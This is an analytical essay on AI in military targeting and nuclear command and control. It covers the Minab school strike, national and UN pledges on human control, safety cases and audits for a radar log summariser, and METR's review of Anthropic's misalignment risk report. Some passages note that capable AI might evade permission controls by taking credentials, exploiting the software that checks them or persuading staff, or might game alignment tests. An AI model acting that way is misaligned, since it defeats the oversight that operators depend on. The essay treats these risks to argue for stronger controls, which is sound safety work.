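On 28 February 2026, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Bloomberg investigation summarised in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). Other counts go as high as 175. The Pentagon opened an investigation in March but had not released its findings by July, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. When the findings reached the press in September, the United States had still not publicly accepted responsibility. Most of what follows therefore comes from officials speaking to journalists.

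The building had once belonged to a neighbouring Iranian military base. It was fenced off between 2013 and 2016, and commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. In 2019 an American analyst recorded the changes in a tool that was not connected to the official target database. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that people reviewed the building several times without updating its entry.

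That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years late, and Congress's auditors had described long-standing problems in 2020. Commanders can also order vetting, an optional, separate check of the intelligence behind a target. One former senior official found it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. Nobody has said publicly whether CENTCOM did it.

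The central error was an out-of-date database entry that listed the school as a naval facility. No public evidence shows that an AI system misread an image or invented a military use for the building. Software that processed the entry correctly would have made the same mistake, and so would a human planner who had only that entry.

Investigators nevertheless included overreliance on AI among the causes. According to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of the American reports, some CENTCOM staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information in the basic intelligence about possible targets. A spokesperson for Palantir, which supplies Maven, said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

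Erfan's headline, that the Pentagon blamed AI, therefore goes too far, because the findings listed beneath it also include old imagery, flawed intelligence and staffing cuts. But AI did have something to do with the strike. If planners had known that the software would not catch an old record, they would have had a much stronger reason to look at a recent photograph.

Defense One argues that CENTCOM acquired targets faster than it could verify them. Speed is probably part of the explanation, but the school had been visible to satellites for about ten years, and there is plenty of time to check a building if someone decides to use it. If checking one fixed target against recent images takes an hour, a team of ten could have checked a thousand targets in two and a half working weeks, before the war began.

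The case also shows why a low error rate can be a poor guide to safety. If the school was the only mistake among roughly 1,000 targets struck that day, the target list was 99.9% accurate. Expected loss depends on the size of the loss as much as on the error rate, and this single error killed more than 150 people.

### Adding more AI after a failure

The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* reports that CENTCOM responded by tightening its targeting procedures and using more AI to verify intelligence. According to Keating, Palantir also changed Maven to review the underlying intelligence again before making recommendations.

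Using AI to fix a failure that involved too much reliance on AI can be reasonable. Some targeting experts want software to compare each target with public services such as Google Maps and send anything odd to a person. A false alarm would take a few minutes to check, and the tool could not add a target to the list. The main danger is that planners would again overestimate how much it catches.

The software's value depends on where it gets its information. Rechecking the same database would not have revealed the school, because the 2019 note was somewhere else. A public map or a recent commercial photograph might have. CENTCOM can easily test this by giving the software old records of buildings whose use has since changed and counting how many it flags. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven and who has written about AI in nuclear command, told the Los Angeles Times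 that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said he could barely find people to fill targeting jobs by 2017. Better software would not remove the need for people who can investigate what it flags.

Sometimes the AI itself is wrong. Keating cites reporting by the Israeli magazine +972 that, early in the war in Gaza, Israeli personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a system for identifying Hamas members as targets, despite evidence that it was wrong in as many as 10% of cases. A better database would have helped in Minab, but a system like Lavender needs either far more accurate identification or reviewers with the time and authority to reject its recommendations.

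### How bad intelligence can weaken a nuclear veto

The chatbot in the ship case could not dispatch aircraft, and American policy left the choice of every target in Iran to people. Both arrangements would satisfy a rule that AI must not decide to use force. In each case, people still made or nearly made a grave mistake because of what they believed a machine had reported or checked.

Shanahan warns that AI in and around nuclear command may give leaders false confidence in the information they rely on. He wants nuclear-armed states to examine their conventional forces, sensors and intelligence systems as well as their nuclear systems. The ship report supports this wider review, because the chatbot had no reported connection to nuclear command and an inspection confined to nuclear systems would have missed it.

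Such errors could also weaken the human veto over a launch. The officers in 1979 and Petrov in 1983 doubted their warnings partly because an attack seemed implausible. An officer's sense of what the other side might do is valuable because it is independent of the sensors, but it depends on intelligence reports. If American forces had boarded the ship and a false missile warning had arrived the next day, an attack would have seemed more plausible, and the officers might not have known that a chatbot was part of the reason.

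A partial remedy is to record which claims in an intelligence report came from an AI system and what evidence a person checked. A warning officer could then give less weight to an unchecked claim, but only if that information stays with the claim when someone summarises the report. Summaries matter because a president with less than ten minutes to decide in a crisis will be listening to one.

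## What governments have promised about AI and nuclear weapons

In the Chinese ship case, people made every decision, and bad information still brought them close to a confrontation. So the value of a promise to keep nuclear weapons under human control depends on whether it covers only the final decision or also the work that leads up to the decision and the work that carries it out. Official texts use three main wordings, which differ a lot in how much they cover.

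The narrowest wording comes from the United States and China. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

The United States, Britain and France have made a broader promise to maintain "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions about using nuclear weapons. They repeated it in France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), a joint statement to a United Nations committee.

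The UN General Assembly's resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), has the broadest wording. It demands human control and oversight of the "command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons" as a whole, until states have eliminated the weapons.

The table applies each wording to four jobs that a state might give an AI system.

| Job for the AI system | US–China statement | US, British and French formula | Resolution 80/23 |
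|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing warning data | No limit | A person must be involved, if the analysis is "critical" | People must keep control and oversight of the system |
| Recommending a response | No limit, if a person makes the choice | A person must be involved, if the advice is "critical" | People must keep control and oversight of the system |
| Transmitting an order | No limit | A person must be involved, if the step is "critical" | People must keep control and oversight of the system |
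| Launching | A person must decide, but a machine may carry out the decision | A person must take part in carrying out the decision | People must keep control, and AI must not start the decision by itself |

### What the wordings leave open

Under the US–China statement, an AI system could assess the warning, rank the options and send the order, as long as a person chose to launch. A president who accepted the system's advice with no practical way to check it would still be keeping the promise.

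The statement also doesn't specify when the person has to decide. For example, Lowther and McGiffin proposed an automatic mode for an American "dead hand", in which software would detect an attack and carry out a response the president had chosen beforehand. A government lawyer could argue that this is consistent with the statement because a human made the decision in advance. Someone else could reply that deciding to use nuclear weapons includes deciding that an attack is really happening, which the software would do.

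The US, British and French formula would probably rule out the automatic mode, because no person would take part at the time in detecting the attack, which informs the decision, or in launching, which carries it out. But the joint statement does not define "critical" or "involvement". An officer who watches a screen while software filters satellite data is involved in some sense, even if they could not spot an error.

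Each government can also decide for itself which actions are critical. For example, a government could easily have classified the equipment behind the June 1980 false alarms as routine, because the equipment only passed on results.

Resolution 80/23 avoids this problem by covering whole systems, but it does not define human control or oversight either. A state could claim to oversee its early-warning software because engineers review its performance every month. Those reviews might improve the system, but they would not help an officer judge a warning when it arrives.

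The resolution's most specific limit is that AI-enabled systems should "not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". This limit might not cover AI advice, because a system that recommends a strike to a president arguably does not initiate the decision.

None of these promises, as worded, would stop a state from using one AI system to interpret both its satellite and its radar data while an officer watches. That would remove the independent check that exposed most of the Cold War false alarms. A more useful promise would specify the check, for example by guaranteeing that warning officers always see data from at least one sensor that no AI system has processed. Officers could follow such a rule, and inspectors inside the government could test it. But it would also reveal something about how the warning system works, which nuclear-armed states dislike.

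### The Seoul summit and China's narrower promise

Many countries without nuclear weapons have endorsed the broader US, British and French formula. At a September 2024 summit in Seoul on responsible military AI, 60 of the 100 countries present adopted a "blueprint for action" that used much the same language, according to GZERO Media's *What We're Watching* (2024). The blueprint is not binding, and China did not sign it.

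Two months later, Xi agreed to the narrower wording with Biden. This suggests that China was willing to promise that a person would decide, but not anything about the steps before and after that decision. China may also have cared more about the forum than the wording and preferred to deal with Washington directly.

Support for such summits has since weakened. At the next one, in A Coruña, Spain, the United States and China both declined to join the declaration on military AI, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. Their decision does not cancel their earlier commitments on nuclear weapons, but it makes these summits a less promising place to negotiate anything stricter.

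### American policy and American law

In October 2024, the Biden administration turned the international statement into an instruction to American officials. The framework accompanying its national security memorandum on AI prohibited government agencies from using AI to remove the human in the loop for actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

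A later president can withdraw or replace such a memorandum without asking Congress, so the joint statement of October 2025 is better evidence of the Trump administration's position. In that statement, the United States repeated the same commitment after the change of president and called it "long-standing".

Congress has put one commitment into statute, which makes it harder to undo. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, it declared it American policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. These safeguards include the checks that show an order is genuine and the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires deliberate human action.

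This law is narrower than the diplomatic formula because it protects the execution of a decision but not the information on which the president bases it. It is also a statement of policy, with no penalty. A ban on funding an automated launch system would be firmer, because officials would need Congress's agreement before building one.

The difference between law and policy matters at the Pentagon because the new AI board there can waive only requirements that are not written into law. The board presumably could not overrule a president's instructions on nuclear weapons, but it might waive testing rules for the intelligence and planning software whose output reaches the president. The 2025 act would not clearly prevent that.

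### How the nuclear-armed states voted

Mexico proposed resolution 80/23, the General Assembly's first on AI in nuclear command. The Assembly demanded human control and urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies that put it into practice. It also urged them to tell other governments voluntarily how they do so, "without prejudice to national security". It called for common understandings and confidence-building measures, and put the subject on its agenda for 2026. The resolution is not legally binding.

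The request to publish policies may not apply to every nuclear-armed state. In UN documents, "nuclear-weapon States" often means only the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises: the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea could argue that the Assembly was not addressing them.

The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The United States, Britain, France, Russia, Israel and North Korea voted against it, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no state with its own nuclear weapons voted in favour.

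The United States, Britain and France objected that the resolution did "not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. The benefits it mentions are mainly in verifying disarmament and reducing nuclear risk. It leaves out the possibility that AI might help a state run its arsenal more safely, for example by detecting a faulty sensor.

The criticism was reasonable, since several friendlier governments made a similar one. Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities. Australia and Switzerland also wanted more about the opportunities but still voted for the resolution, so the criticism did not oblige anyone to vote no.

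Russia raised more fundamental objections in a speech recorded in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). Its delegate argued that states should not separate nuclear AI from the rest of strategic stability, and that the nuclear-armed states should be the main participants in any discussion. Russia also called the resolution premature, arguing that governments had not agreed on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" means, so any commitment would be open to very different interpretations.

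Russia was right that the resolution lacks definitions. Switzerland, which supported the resolution, also complained that it did not address what human control requires for nuclear weapons in particular. But missing definitions are a reason to negotiate some, and the resolution asks governments to develop "common understandings". Leaving that work to the nuclear-armed states would also exclude the countries that would be harmed by a mistaken war they had no say in.

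India said that humans would take any decision to use its nuclear weapons. According to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), it abstained because it considered the subject too complex and the concepts too unsettled, thought AI might improve nuclear command, and did not want to stigmatise a whole technology.

Pakistan thought the resolution too narrow because AI could also create nuclear dangers outside command systems. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) adds that Pakistan wanted the text to recognise how much states differ in how they run command systems and in what they disclose. It describes China's reasons for abstaining as similar to those of the other nuclear powers.

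Pakistan's point about risks outside nuclear command deserves more attention than it received. For example, the resolution would not have covered the chatbot in the ship case.

Mexico had already softened the text to win support. Egypt voted in favour but regretted that the draft had lost much of its ambition and that the nuclear powers had "still elected to turn their back". The changes won no votes from nuclear-armed states, though they may have won votes from other states and persuaded China, India and Pakistan to abstain instead of voting no.

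### Diplomacy in 2026

A second resolution, on military AI in general, passed on the same day by 167 votes to 5. The United States had supported a similar text in 2024 but voted against this one. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that American diplomats warned of a "global governance regime" with central control over a critical technology. Britain, France and China neither opposed the resolution nor abstained, so their reservations about the nuclear resolution did not extend to every UN discussion of military AI.

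That second resolution led to three days of informal talks in Geneva in June 2026. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes them as the first meeting of this kind under UN auspices. Informal talks produce no obligations, but they could be a good place to start on the missing definitions, because diplomats can try out wording without committing their governments.

Mexico also continued its campaign in November, when its foreign minister, Roberto Velasco, described an initiative to keep AI from making decisions about the use of weapons of mass destruction, according to *México busca impedir que IA decida uso de armas de destrucción masiva* (Luna, 2026). This category normally includes chemical and biological weapons as well as nuclear ones, so it is broader than the scope of resolution 80/23. But Velasco's description, like the US–China statement, concerns decisions,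 and a text limited to decisions would not cover the analysis behind them.

At a conference in early December, the 75 countries that have ratified the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for those weapons to remain under human control. The nuclear powers did not attend (Periódico Zócalo, *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares*, 2026). Such appeals show that many governments share the concern, but only the countries that have nuclear weapons can keep them under human control.

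### A first step, or a promise that costs nothing?

Supporters of these texts see them as a shared minimum that governments can build on. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists called resolution 80/23 "a major steppingstone", as quoted in CounterPunch's *Is Artificial Intelligence in Charge of Nuclear Weapons?* (2026). The Bulletin argued that the resolution moves the debate from who makes the final decision to how AI might cause escalation earlier in the process. That is the right direction, since people have the most trouble checking a machine's output in those earlier steps.

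Mennesson and Harjani also value the resolution mainly as a start that gives governments a regular place to discuss the subject and a common standard to cite. They think four of the five recognised nuclear powers opposed it partly because even a non-binding text can create expectations about how they should behave.

The American vote is weak evidence for this explanation, because in the same session the United States opposed several resolutions that states had previously adopted without a vote (Bjertén and Varella, 2025, *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*). The British and French votes are harder to explain as part of a broader pattern of opposition, because both governments accepted the general resolution on military AI and rejected only the one about their own arsenals.

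The main criticism is that the promises forbid something no nuclear-armed state admits to planning. The Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) reproduces a comparison by Alice Saltini of the European Leadership Network of the uses of AI discussed in the United States, China and Russia. All three countries are interested in AI for early warning and supporting command decisions. The Russian sources also mention using AI to help plan retaliation.

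The US–China statement permits all of these uses, so the two governments gave up very little by agreeing to it. The US, British and French wording requires a person to be involved in at least some of them but forbids none.

A promise that a human will decide reduces the risk of a mistaken launch only if the human sometimes rejects the machine's advice when it is wrong, and none of the official texts sets a standard for that.

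Still, a promise that is easy to keep today may be useful later. Schwartz and Horowitz's experiments suggest that a leader could gain a small advantage by announcing an automated nuclear threat. A leader who had promised human control would have to break that promise publicly to make the threat, and other governments would have a clear reason to object. The promise also gives the leader's own officials an argument against such a system before anyone builds it.

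The promise could also help in a crisis. If American leaders believe that a person in Beijing has to decide before China launches, they have more reason to call and less reason to fear that a software error will start a war within minutes. But this works only if they believe the promise, which outsiders have almost no way to check.

The promises are a real but small first step. The US–China statement rules out the most reckless arrangement, in which a machine makes the decision to use nuclear weapons, and it matters that two rivals agreed on this. The obvious next steps would be for China to accept the words "informing and executing", and for every government that uses them to list the actions it considers critical. If a government's list left out early-warning analysis, its rivals would at least know that the promise didn't cover it.

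## How a limited deployment is justified and audited

None of the official promises about AI and nuclear weapons explains how a government would show, even to itself, that it had kept them. Engineers in other dangerous industries handle this problem by writing a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and carmakers and hospitals now use them too.

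A safety case covers one system doing one job in one place. An engineer can support a claim like "This model cannot change the radar's settings," and somebody else can try to disprove it, whereas "Our model is safe" is too vague to argue for.

### Lacking the ability and lacking the means

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, applied the method to advanced AI and sorted the possible arguments into four types. In their example, a diamond may be safe from a robber because the robber is an infant (inability), is in jail (control) or does not steal (trustworthiness), or because the head of a security company vouches for the diamond's safety (deference).

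An inability argument has to hold even if someone removes every restriction on the model. Testers list the ways the model could cause a catastrophe, design harmless tasks that require similar skills, train the model to do those tasks, and show that it still fails. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would rely mostly on inability arguments, and that these would stop working as models became more capable.

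Limits on tasks and actions support a control argument instead. The model may have the skill to cause the harm, but it lacks the access it would need. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) points out that even a very capable agent cannot misuse a credential that was never issued. The control argument should therefore still hold for a better model, though an inability argument may not.

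This is mostly right, but too optimistic about very capable systems, which might find somebody else's credential, exploit a flaw in the software that checks credentials, or persuade a person who has access. Permissions can also combine. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that cannot read sensitive data but can approve another user's request to read it.

A safety case is harder to undermine when it combines several types of argument. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reworks a safety case that relied on inability and lists its "defeaters", facts or doubts that would undermine a claim. Many of them would have defeated an inability argument alone, but they did less damage to the new version, which relied heavily on control measures.

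### A summariser for a radar's maintenance logs

Suppose the American military wants a language model to summarise the maintenance logs of one of its five missile-warning radars. Every week the model would read the technicians' entries, write a two-page summary and list parts that may be failing. A mistake could matter a great deal, even though the job looks harmless, because the radar is the independent check on the warning satellites.

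Clymer and colleagues propose six steps, which start by defining the system and the outcomes it must not cause and end by assessing how its parts interact. For a system with narrow permissions, the work can go in this order:

1. List the possible harms.
2. List the tasks.
3. Map every permission and every route by which the output could reach a decision.
4. State the safety claim.
5. Gather evidence for the claim and look for facts that would defeat it.
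6. Set conditions for withdrawing the system.

The most obvious harm is that the system changes the radar's settings and makes a false missile appear on the screen, but errors in its summary are more likely. The summary could omit a real fault, so that the radar fails when officers need it to check a false satellite alarm. It could invent a fault, and technicians might switch off a working radar for an afternoon. It could also make the radar seem unreliable, so that an officer dismisses a genuine detection.

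The task list should state what the system will not do. Here it may summarise entries and suggest parts to inspect. It may not order repairs, read the radar's live signals or estimate for commanders how far they can trust the radar.

The system is permitted only to read a copy of the logs and write to one folder. The routes its output can take from there are slower to map because some of them run through people. A technician reads the summary, opens a work order and takes the radar off the air. The site commander reads the same summary and copies a sentence into the daily status report, which goes to the duty team at NORAD. Nobody would find that second route by examining software. A chatbot's claim about a Chinese ship spread through the military in a similar way, in a report that looked ordinary.

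The top claim could be that, for the next six months, using this version of the model to summarise this radar's logs will not materially increase the chance of a false attack warning or a missed attack. Three claims support it.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | A fact that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The system has no write access to the radar or its logs | A hardware link that carries data out of the radar's network but not back in; failed attempts to write from the system's own account | A forgotten maintenance account that the system can use still has write access |
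| Its output has no route into the warning channel | A map of connections; a search of past status reports for sentences from summaries; interviews with each shift | An officer pastes the summary into the status report to save time |
| Technicians confirm faults independently | Signed inspection records; tests with planted errors; an unchanged schedule of routine inspections | Managers cut routine inspections because the summaries have been so good |

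The first claim is the strongest because, if the link physically cannot carry data towards the radar, the model cannot use it to reach the radar, however good it is at breaking into computers. Engineers still have to check that no other connection exists.

The third claim is the weakest because it depends on people's habits, and confirming reported faults catches only false reports. A technician who opens the cabinet to check a reported fault will see if the part is actually working. But if the summary omits a real fault, the technician has nothing to confirm, and only the routine inspections can catch it. The site therefore has to keep doing some of those inspections, even though the summaries seem to make them unnecessary.

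There will be pressure to extend the system's job beyond reading maintenance logs. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) suggests that AI could look for odd patterns in sensor readings and help operators recognise a warning caused by faulty equipment. This is a reasonable idea given how the 1980 alarms started, but it would need a new safety case because it would put the system's verdict directly into the warning channel. Officers would have only minutes to check that verdict, and a mistaken "the sensor is faulty" could lead them to dismiss a real attack.

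Withdrawal conditions work best when people agree on them before anyone depends on the system. The site could stop using the summariser if anybody finds a write permission, if its text turns up in a status report, if auditors cannot rule out that technicians miss more than a tenth of its errors, or if the supplier changes the model without a new test. Clymer and colleagues want auditors to keep checking whether a safety case holds and to revoke approval at once if it does not. A site will stop using the system only if it can manage without it, so technicians should read the full logs themselves for part of the time, such as one week a month.

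If the safety case takes 200 hours to prepare and two hours a week to maintain, and the summaries save ten hours a week, the site recovers the time it spent after 25 weeks, almost the whole six months. The safety case for a second radar would take less time because much of the argument carries over, although somebody would have to check the permissions and routes again for that radar.

### "Paper safety"

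Safety cases can become documents that rubber-stamp a decision, which Feakins and colleagues, borrowing a phrase from engineers, call "paper safety". They criticise AI researchers for writing safety cases mainly about deployment, after a system already exists. An aircraft engine is safe because of design decisions that engineers made over years, and final tests are only one part of the argument for its safety. For the radar, this means choosing the one-way link before connecting the model, instead of connecting it first and justifying that afterwards.

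Clymer and colleagues worry that the people who write a safety case will leave out dangers and that evaluators will fail to notice. An inquiry raised a similar concern after the crash of a British Nimrod military aircraft. Clymer and colleagues propose adding a "risk case", in which outside experts argue that the system is dangerous, so that evaluators hear both sides. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence has already considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases rather than accompany them.

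A full trial would be excessive for a small system like the summariser. A technician from another site could fill in the third column of the table in an afternoon, which would provide much of the same benefit.

### What an auditor tests

An auditor needs a claim precise enough to check. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) says the claim must specify a policy, the actions and period it covers, the records that would determine whether the claim is true, who writes those records, and a rule for reaching a verdict. The organisation must set all of these before anyone looks at the evidence.

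Zhao gives the invented example of a firm that says a person approves every external email its agent sends. In March, the agent emails a document to a press address after a user clicks "confirm" in the chat window. The agent's log records the confirmation, and the mail gateway records the delivery. But the firm's policy requires approvals to be recorded on a separate authorisation server, which has no approval for this email. If the server's log is complete, this one email contradicts the firm's claim for the whole month.

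Supporting the claim is much harder, because the auditor has to know about every email, including any the agent did not log. The firm lost the server's records for another email when it moved its storage. Zhao calls that case "undecidable", which is more honest than counting a missing record as a pass.

For the radar, the auditor would first check which permissions the system actually has, because the design document records only what was intended. The auditor should log in with the system's account and try to change a file. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) describes agents in a financial firm whose tools had broader access than their customer-identity checks required. Nobody had misused the access, but it was still an audit finding, because a regulated firm has to show that its agent could not have exceeded its mandate.

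Checking permissions avoids the enormous number of trials that an auditor who only watches behaviour would need under the 3/n rule. Permissions can in principle be listed completely, and one the system lacks stays absent until someone adds it. But the list only shows the permissions at the time of the audit, so software should compare the current permissions with the approved list every day.

The auditor then compares the summariser's log with the file server's. If the summariser's log shows 1,200 files read in a month and the server's shows 1,203, the auditor needs an explanation for the other three. This comparison works only because the summariser cannot write to the server's log. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) adds that a record should never list something as "verified" without stating who or what checked it, what evidence was used, and how separate the checker was from the system.

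Testing the technicians requires summaries with known errors. Years-old logs are a good source because later repairs showed which parts were failing. The auditor can run the summariser on these logs and collect its mistakes, which may be harder to spot than invented ones. The auditor can then put the faulty summaries into the technicians' normal work and tell them which ones were tests before anyone touches the radar.

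Suppose the technicians catch 57 of 60 errors. They missed 5%, but from a sample this small the auditor can say with 95% confidence only that the true miss rate is below about 12%. The condition requires auditors to rule out a miss rate above 10%, so this result would not meet it. Missing 3 of 80 errors would be enough to meet it.

The site can then widen the system's use gradually. For the first two months, nobody acts on the summaries, and the auditor compares them with what technicians found on their own. Next, technicians use the summaries but still read the full logs. The site waits for another test before technicians cut back to reading the full logs one week a month and before a second radar gets the system.

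The military has good reason to stop before all five radars have the model, because one flaw in it could then hide the same type of fault in all of them. The military should also keep the model out of the ground stations that process satellite data, so that the radars remain an independent check.

### METR's review of Anthropic's safety claim

Showing that a summariser has no connection to a radar is much easier than showing that a powerful general model is trustworthy. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) attempted something closer to the second. It argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which models pursue aims their developers did not intend, was low. The argument has eight main claims, the first being that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. It treats reversible threats from the company's own use of its models separately from irreversible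 ones.

In October, METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July, but they agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. This is the inability argument, so their agreement will count for less as models become more capable.

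They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They could still accept the report's conclusion while rejecting much of its argument, just as a doctor can believe that a patient is probably healthy and also that the patient's test could not have found the disease.

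According to a security blogger's reading, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had raised its own rating from "very low" to "low" since its previous report. The company also disclosed that it had overlooked an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that guard against chemical and biological misuse. A routine audit should catch this sort of failure, since doing so only requires testing the safeguard regularly.

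The October review was not that sort of audit. Jurkovic and colleagues based it entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe it as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

METR had far more access for its next review. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The added access also came with more secrecy. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other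 developers. Readers at least know that the redactions exist, but they have to take METR's word for much of what was redacted.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks talk of auditing AI companies is premature. Companies rarely make structured claims about risk that somebody could cleanly prove or disprove. Nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control, and a good score on an alignment test may only mean the model learned to do well on such tests.

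This is a strong objection to certifying models as trustworthy, but also an argument for restricting them, because an auditor with today's methods can check whether an account has write access, whatever the model's intentions are.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act will require that the people who oversee high-risk systems be able to understand the systems' limitations and stay alert to automation bias. It will also require the systems to record events automatically. But Zhao notes that this rule does not specify which records would settle a particular claim, so a company could keep millions of log entries and still be unable to show that a person approved each action.

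American federal agencies have a similar category, "high-impact" AI, for systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memo M-25-21, which gave agencies a year to meet minimum standards for such systems or stop using them. An agency's chief AI officer can waive individual requirements.

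The newest American commitments apply to companies. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors.

| Rule | Main requirements | Date |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Automatic records and effective human oversight | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as hiring; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as machinery |
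| US memo on high-impact AI in federal agencies | Testing before use, an impact assessment, monitoring and human oversight | April 2026 |
| White House agreement with six companies | Internal safety teams and outside auditors | 31 December 2026; minimum standards for internal controls due by 31 January 2027 |

Of these deadlines, only the federal memo's has passed. The White House deadlines are also in an awkward order, because companies must hire auditors a month before the standards for internal controls are due. Hiring early gives auditors time to learn how a company works, but they cannot reach a meaningful verdict until they have the standards. The commitments are voluntary, so a company that fell short would face embarrassment but no legal penalty.

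None of these rules would cover the radar. The EU law exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, the federal memo exempts national security systems, and the White House agreement concerns what companies do internally. The armed forces therefore have to impose audits on themselves, or a legislature has to order them to.

### Nuclear fail-safe reviews

In December 2021, the US Congress passed a law requiring the defence secretary to commission an independent review of the safety, security and reliability of American nuclear weapons and related systems, according to *Global Nuclear Fail-Safe*, published by the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network (APLN), a group that works on nuclear risk. The review ended in 2024, and Congress received a briefing. It was the first in more than 30 years, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), which had lobbied for it.

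Such a fail-safe review looks for ways a weapon could go off by accident, without authorization or because of a false warning, and recommends practical safeguards. NTI's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* mentions coded locks, the two-person rule and physical switches that prevent detonation even if other safeguards fail. Each state reviews its own arsenal, so the reviewers can see secrets that no foreign inspector would. They are independent of the people who run the weapons but not of the government, which can ignore their findings without the public knowing.

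In September 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative called for AI-informed reviews, arguing that AI may have invalidated three assumptions behind earlier reviews: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgment remains central to decisions, and that engineers can adequately test new technology. It also said that the people who build advanced models generally do not understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators do not understand the models. A review team would therefore need expertise in both advanced models and nuclear operations.

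The proposal, like Shanahan's, extends beyond the command system to intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and the wider information that leaders rely on in a crisis. This breadth could make the review too large to finish.

Reviewers could keep the audit manageable by starting with the president's decision and working backwards. They could list the information that reaches the president in the few minutes available, then trace each item to its source and mark every point where an AI system has selected, interpreted or rewritten it. This would exclude AI systems that don't affect that information, such as one that sorts payroll. Reviewers should pay most attention to places where two supposedly independent items pass through the same model. This would also test whether decision-makers can always check AI conclusions against other independent sources, as the Center for Arms Control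 and Non-Proliferation recommends.

Reviews would also have to be much more frequent. A 30-year interval may be tolerable for a mechanical switch, but the Pentagon now wants new models in use within 30 days of their release. A more realistic schedule would be a full review every few years, with a smaller check whenever someone changes a model, a permission or a data source on the map.

### What one state can show another

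A fail-safe review may convince a government that its own limits work, but a rival has little reason to believe the result. Traditional arms control dealt with this by letting inspectors count weapons. Under New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces until it expired in February 2026, each side could visit the other's bases and compare the missiles there with an agreed list.

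Software permissions are much harder to inspect than missile forces. Building a secret missile force takes factories, crews and years, and satellites may detect it. Giving an AI system permission to transmit a launch order can take one line in a file, which an administrator could remove before the inspectors arrive and restore after they leave. Inspectors would have to examine the software actually in use, every account and every connection, and this is the information an attacker would most want. Even then, they could not rule out a second system in another building.

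States can offer some weaker evidence without revealing secrets. They could list the actions they consider critical and confirm when a fail-safe review took place and who led it. A specific promise, such as keeping one sensor's data free of AI processing, is easier to disprove than a general pledge of human control, because a leak or an accident investigation could contradict it. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) similarly argues that agreements need to turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards.

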